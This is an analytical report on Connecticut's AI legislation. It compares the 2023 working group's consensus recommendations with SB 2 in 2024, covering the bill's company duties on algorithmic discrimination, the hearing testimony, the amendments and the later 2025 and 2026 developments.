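The report is 255 pages long, but its recommendations are fairly modest. The group encouraged government agencies to keep exploring uses of AI, including in health care, criminal justice and law enforcement. According to CT Mirror, this part of the report contained no specific policy proposals. It therefore does little to meet the request for best practices on equitable use, which are especially important in policing and criminal justice because errors there can deprive people of their liberty.

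The group was more specific about the economy. Besides training, it recommended incentives for AI businesses, starting with health care, defense and finance, and help for all businesses in adopting digital technology. It wanted the state to explore giving researchers and companies access to more powerful computers. It also asked for free-standing online courses on using AI responsibly and for a single point of contact for AI businesses at the Department of Economic and Community Development.

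On regulation, the members agreed on these points:

- The state should act against deepfakes in elections and against intimate images made or shared without consent.
- Any Connecticut law should align with relevant global standards.
- AI used in scientific research for the common good should be exempt from regulation.
- Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could be exempt if they met transparency requirements.
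- A permanent advisory committee should bring together business, education and government.

The exemptions are a little odd because the list proposes so few rules they could apply to. They make sense if the members expected the legislature to regulate companies anyway and wanted to protect researchers and open-source developers. The open-source exemption depends on transparency requirements, but the group had left out model cards, the most concrete transparency measure it had considered.

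The recommendation on global standards may matter more than it seems, because a senator who wanted impact assessments could argue that they followed from it. CT Mirror identifies the European Union's AI Act as the most relevant standard, and that law requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them. The argument would go too far, though, because members who endorse alignment with foreign rules in general have not endorsed each of those rules for Connecticut.

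CT Mirror also reports that the group wanted creators and distributors of AI models to be accountable for content made with them, but the group's report does not list this among its recommendations. Such a rule could make a company liable for a fake video that a stranger produced with its software.

The list also omits a Connecticut AI bill of rights, though the act specifically called for advice on one. Most of what a bill of rights would have added to existing law, such as a right to opt out of an automated decision or to reach a human, would have placed new duties on companies, and the members disagreed most about such duties.

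CT Mirror's account gives no reason for these omissions and mentions no vote. The most likely explanation is that the group listed only what nearly everyone could accept. CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) calls the recommendations "consensus items" and says the group did not reach consensus on everything. Under that practice, a few opponents could keep an item off the list, even though the act would have let six votes add it. Time was probably a factor too, because three days is not long to decide who should test AI systems and who should see the results.

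The group left impact assessments off its list but did not advise the legislature against them. Maroney, who had no vote in the group, could still vote on them in the Senate.

Behzadan also suggested an alliance of universities, companies and public bodies to promote AI in the state, but the final list omitted it. The idea needed no legislation, and the Connecticut AI Alliance began work in March 2025 with the support of 16 academic institutions. In a release dated September 2, 2026, the Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) reported the first meeting of another temporary AI working group.

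## How far SB 2 followed the working group's recommendations

Maroney and 21 other senators proposed SB 2 on the first day of the 2024 session, according to CT Mirror. That was February 7, six days after the working group's deadline, and the full 37-page text followed on February 21. The bill already included many of the group's recommendations, as MultiState reported, and the short gap made it natural to treat the bill as the group's work. CT Examiner's *Connecticut Lawmakers Take on AI Regulation in New Bill* went further than MultiState and listed the bill's anti-discrimination rules for companies among the group's suggestions.

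That stronger claim holds only if the legislature asked for advice on private-sector rules, the group recommended them, and SB 2 carried them out.

In section 5 of the 2023 act, the legislature asked the working group for recommendations, though a report advising against new rules would also have satisfied the act. Mahdavi and Ferguson wrote in 2023 that the act had "laid the groundwork" for a 2024 bill on private-sector AI.

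SB 2 went further than the working group recommended. The group's members agreed on some rules that would bind private companies and individuals, such as limits on deepfakes, but not on requiring companies to test AI for discrimination. CBIA's statement that the group reached no consensus on private-sector regulation is therefore slightly too strong. Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a member of the group, was more exact when he told lawmakers that sections 1 to 7 were "far more extensive than what the task force recommended".

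### What the bill required of companies

Those seven sections of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were mainly about "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as a condition in which an automated tool "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" on people because of a protected characteristic, such as age or race. An increased risk was enough, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The bill did not define "unjustified".

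The main duties applied to high-risk systems, which were those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "controlling factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a resident's access to, or the cost of, things like jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. The bill called these residents "consumers", so a job applicant counted as one.

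Suppose a software firm sells a Hartford insurer a program that scores job applicants, and the insurer interviews only the top 40 of 400. The firm is the developer and the insurer is the deployer. From July 1, 2025, both would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

The developer would have had to tell the insurer what the program was for, what its limits were, what type of data it was trained on and how it had been tested. The developer would also have had to give the insurer what it needed for its own assessment, through documents such as model cards, which the working group had discussed but left off its list. If the developer found that the program had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

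The insurer had more to do:

- set up a risk management program before using the software
- complete an impact assessment covering, among other things, the risks of discrimination, the steps taken to eliminate them and the monitoring planned after launch
- repeat the assessment within 90 days of any substantial change to the software, and check every year that it was not discriminating
- tell applicants that the software was in use and describe it in plain language
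- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

It would not have had to tell a rejected applicant why the program had given a low score.

Two further sections went beyond high-risk systems. Section 4 covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. From 2026, developers would have had to assess their generative AI systems and guard against harms including invasions of privacy and violations of intellectual property. Section 5 would have required businesses to make sure people knew when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it was obvious.

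Only the attorney general could enforce these rules. For the first year, companies would have had 60 days to fix any violation the attorney general considered fixable. The bill presumed that a company that met its specific requirements had used reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. It also offered a defense to companies that followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), if they found the violation themselves, corrected it within 60 days and showed that they had mitigated any harm.

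### Matching the recommendations to the bill

The rest of the bill followed the working group much more closely.

| Consensus recommendation | SB 2 as introduced in February 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exploring AI in state government | Section 12: agencies study generative AI and may propose pilot projects | Yes |
| Put AI training in workforce programs | Section 14 | Yes |
| Free-standing online courses, including responsible use | Section 15: Connecticut Citizens AI Academy at Charter Oak State College | Yes |
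| Certificates for employees and small businesses | Section 16: community college programs | Yes |
| Better access to powerful computers | Section 17: a plan for high-performance computing and a secure computing cluster | Yes |
| Act on intimate images shared without consent | Section 9: extends an existing crime to synthetic images | Yes |
| Act on election deepfakes | Sections 10 and 11: ban on deceptive media for 90 days before an election, unless it has a disclaimer | Yes |
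| Permanent advisory committee | Section 8: Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council | Yes |
| Incentives for AI businesses | Section 17: a symposium, but no incentives | Partly |
| Help businesses adopt digital technology | Sections 14 and 16: broadband outreach and small-business courses | Partly |
| Align with global standards | Sections 1, 3 and 7: an international definition of an AI system, and recognized risk frameworks | Partly |
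| Exempt scientific research for the common good | Section 6: protects public-interest research under independent oversight | Partly |
| Possible exemption for open-source models | Section 4: exemption from some duties on general-purpose models | Partly |
| Professional development for teachers | None | No |
| Single contact for AI businesses | None | No |
| None | Section 2: developers' duty of care, documentation and reports | No |
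| None | Section 3: deployers' duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and notices | No |
| None | Section 4: duties on developers of generative AI | No |
| None | Section 5: telling consumers that they are dealing with AI | No |

Eight of the working group's 15 recommendations have a clear counterpart in SB 2, five have a partial one and two have none. These figures fit CBIA's description of the bill as including "many, but not all" of the recommendations. But the four sections of SB 2 that match no recommendation contain nearly everything that made the bill controversial.

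Some of the partial matches are weak. For example, the developer of an open-source general-purpose model could have skipped the requirements on data and performance, but would still have had to complete an impact assessment if the model generated content. Section 4 also went well beyond the accountability for AI-made content that CT Mirror attributed to the group.

The advisory council would have been a permanent version of the working group. It would have kept the same ten voting seats and added two for the General Law Committee's chairs, which would have given Maroney a vote.

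### Where the company duties came from

The sections of SB 2 that match none of the working group's recommendations most closely resemble AB 331, a California bill whose sponsor had spoken to the group. That bill, *Automated decision tools* (California Legislature, 2023), defined an automated decision tool as a system that uses AI and has been "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to," make consequential decisions or be a controlling factor in them. SB 2 defines the term in almost the same words.

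Both bills define algorithmic discrimination using the same 12 characteristics, though SB 2 lists them alphabetically. These include reproductive health and limited English, which are not on the 2023 act's list for state agencies. The act's list includes marital status and lawful source of income, which neither bill names.

The White House Blueprint, which the working group had to assess, had already described algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts, so SB 2 drew on it. The wording probably came through California. The Hartford Business Journal reported that Maroney also served on a multistate AI task force, and he may have received the wording there.

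SB 2 left out the parts of AB 331 that would have given the public most power over companies.

| | 2023 act | AB 331 (April 2023) | SB 2 (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess a system used for decisions | The state agency | Developer and deployer, every year | Deployer |
| Who must receive the assessment | Nobody | California's Civil Rights Department, within 60 days | The attorney general, if an investigation requires it |
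| Right to avoid the system | No | Yes, for fully automated decisions, where technically feasible | No |
| New right to sue | No | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Exemption for small employers | Not applicable | Fewer than 25 employees, unless the tool affected more than 999 people a year | No |

AB 331 also covered government agencies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023) called it a "significant, meaningful attempt" to set policy for private and public use. AB 331 officially died on February 1, 2024, the day the Connecticut group's report was due, so SB 2 borrowed from a bill that had never taken effect.

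Connecticut's own 2023 act was another likely source, since it already required agencies to assess AI for discrimination. SB 2 was clearer than the act about what an assessment must contain, but less clear about when it must be done. The act barred agencies from implementing a system before assessing it, while SB 2 said only that a company deploying a high-risk system "shall complete" an assessment. A company could have argued that it was free to start using the system first.

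Much of the rest follows Maroney's late-2023 plan for companies to certify their own testing, although SB 2 added a duty to report discrimination once a company discovered it. Maroney also told the Hartford Business Journal that the group was considering watermarks for AI-generated media and would probably recommend disclosure rules for businesses. Neither idea was in the group's final list of recommendations, but SB 2 included both. Section 4 required developers of general-purpose models to label and trace synthetic media where feasible.

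The most contested parts of SB 2 were ideas that the working group had heard or discussed but not recommended. The 2023 act left Maroney free to propose them.

### The dispute at the February hearing

Industry groups cited the gap between the report and the bill in opposing sections 1 to 7. At the committee's hearing on February 29, Gilrein repeated TechNet's request to wait for federal guidance and asked lawmakers to hold those sections until the next session. Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy & Security Coalition wanted the bill to "align more closely" with the group's recommendations. CBIA's Wyatt Bosworth said that the sections that lacked consensus could have unintended consequences and that the bill could "chill AI innovation".

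Consensus is a poor measure of whether a rule is good, since industry held at least four of the group's ten votes and companies would have had to pay for the testing. CBIA strongly supported the bill's workforce sections, some of which it had helped to shape. CBIA and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering had surveyed more than 2,000 small businesses, and CBIA credited that work for the investments in computing and training.

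CBIA also made the bill sound stricter than it was. It told members that a company's risk policy "must be based on" NIST's framework or one chosen by the attorney general. The bill required the policy to be reasonable, considering the company's size and either one of those frameworks or another recognized one.

The cost of compliance was still a fair objection to SB 2. N. Kane Bennett, a Middletown lawyer, told the Hartford Business Journal that assessment rules would favor large corporations with compliance departments. Nick Donofrio, the working group's co-chair, had predicted that any new rules would not cost companies "a tremendous amount of money". But SB 2 had no small-employer exemption like California's, so a business with ten workers would have needed a risk program and an impact assessment to use high-risk hiring software.

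In his comments to CT Mirror, Maroney answered the request for delay better than the complaint about consensus. He said algorithms had already shown bias and that the legislature would have to "come back and tweak it every year". Waiting would have left people without the bill's protections in the meantime. But yearly changes would have been expensive for companies that had just built compliance programs around the previous version.

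The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, thought the bill was too weak. It objected mainly to the phrase "controlling factor". Vendors almost always say that their software only assists people, so the Hartford insurer could claim that its recruiters made the decisions and that the program was therefore not high-risk. It would then owe applicants no notice, and applicants who didn't know about the program could not challenge the claim. The center pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit. Researchers had found that few companies published the audits required by that law.

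This is the most serious criticism of the text, because it affects whether any of the main duties apply. The center wanted the bill to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making," a consequential decision. That wording would close the loophole but might also cover a calendar program that uses AI to schedule interviews. A definition based on whether the software ranks, scores or rejects people would have been narrower and harder to evade.

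The center also wanted independent assessors, explanations within 14 days, a right to opt out and enforcement by the state's human rights commission. Its claim that nothing in the bill would require companies to resolve the risks they found was less convincing, because Section 3 required a program to "identify, document and eliminate" known or reasonably foreseeable risks. A company that ignored those risks would also have found it hard to meet the duty of reasonable care. But the bill did not expressly forbid a company from using a system that had failed its assessment.

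TechNet and the center disagreed about the bill's contents, but both suggested waiting. The center said a delay of a few months, or even until the next session, would be better than a law that conflicted with existing civil rights protections.

Other witnesses were also divided. CT Examiner reported that Hartford HealthCare supported the bill, while the Connecticut Hospital Association called it "unworkable" for health care. Republican Senator Tony Hwang and union representatives objected to giving the attorney general sole power to enforce the bill. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted a workers' representative on the advisory council, which had no seat reserved for one.

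### What the April 2024 substitute changed

The General Law Committee unanimously approved an amended bill in March, according to CBIA. The April 23 substitute for the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) met some of the critics' requests. It let the consumer protection commissioner enforce the rules alongside the attorney general and gave the human rights commission a role in cases against deployers. It also excluded self-testing for bias and efforts to diversify an applicant pool from the definition of algorithmic discrimination. Without the exclusion for self-testing, a company might have feared that testing a biased system would itself break the law.

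A change to the definition of a high-risk system weakened the bill. The February text covered any AI system that was a controlling factor in a consequential decision when a company used it. The April text covered only systems that someone had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for such decisions. If an employer pasted résumés into an ordinary chatbot and interviewed only the people it chose, the February version would probably have applied, but the April version probably would not.

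The substitute kept the phrase "controlling factor". It let deployers withhold "confidential or proprietary information" as well as trade secrets. The center had asked the committee to remove that same exception for developers.

### Lamont's opposition and what became law

The Senate passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024, by 24 votes to 12, but the session ended on May 8 without a House vote. Governor Lamont had threatened a veto because he feared strict rules would hold back innovation and did not want Connecticut to regulate the industry largely on its own. Avoiding a patchwork of state laws was a reasonable aim, but it did not protect residents while Congress failed to act.

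On May 17, Colorado enacted a law with duties for AI developers and deployers, which weakened the argument that Connecticut would be going first. *Senate Democrats Announce Caucus Priority Bill Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a December release from the Connecticut Senate Democrats, called Colorado's law the country's first comprehensive AI law. The release also made another AI bill, again numbered SB 2, a priority for 2025.

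The 2025 committee text (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025) redefined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that "results in" unlawful treatment or impact, so an increased risk was no longer enough. The text also replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful", which tied the bill to existing discrimination law, as the Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted. It added duties for "integrators", companies that build another firm's AI system into their own products.

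The Senate then amended the bill again. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), from October 2026 deployers of high-risk systems would have had to let people correct their information and appeal adverse decisions. These rights would have helped a rejected applicant more than the 2024 bill's notice alone. They would have applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is probably easier to meet than "controlling factor".

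The Senate passed this version in May 2025 by 32 votes to 4, a much wider margin than the year before. Lamont still considered broad state regulation premature and a risk to innovation, and the House again did not vote on the bill.

Several of the group's recommendations became law separately. The legislature approved the AI Academy in 2024, after SB 2 had failed, and Charter Oak State College opened it in 2025. In 2025 the legislature made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images without consent, but the limits on election deepfakes did not pass with that measure.

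The 2026 act omits the general duties on companies that were central to the 2024 bill. It does not create a general obligation to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination or to complete an impact assessment for every high-risk system.

The act also provides for the new working group that had begun meeting by September. The group's report is due by February 1, 2027, about four weeks after the next legislative session opens, so lawmakers may draft new AI bills before they have its advice.
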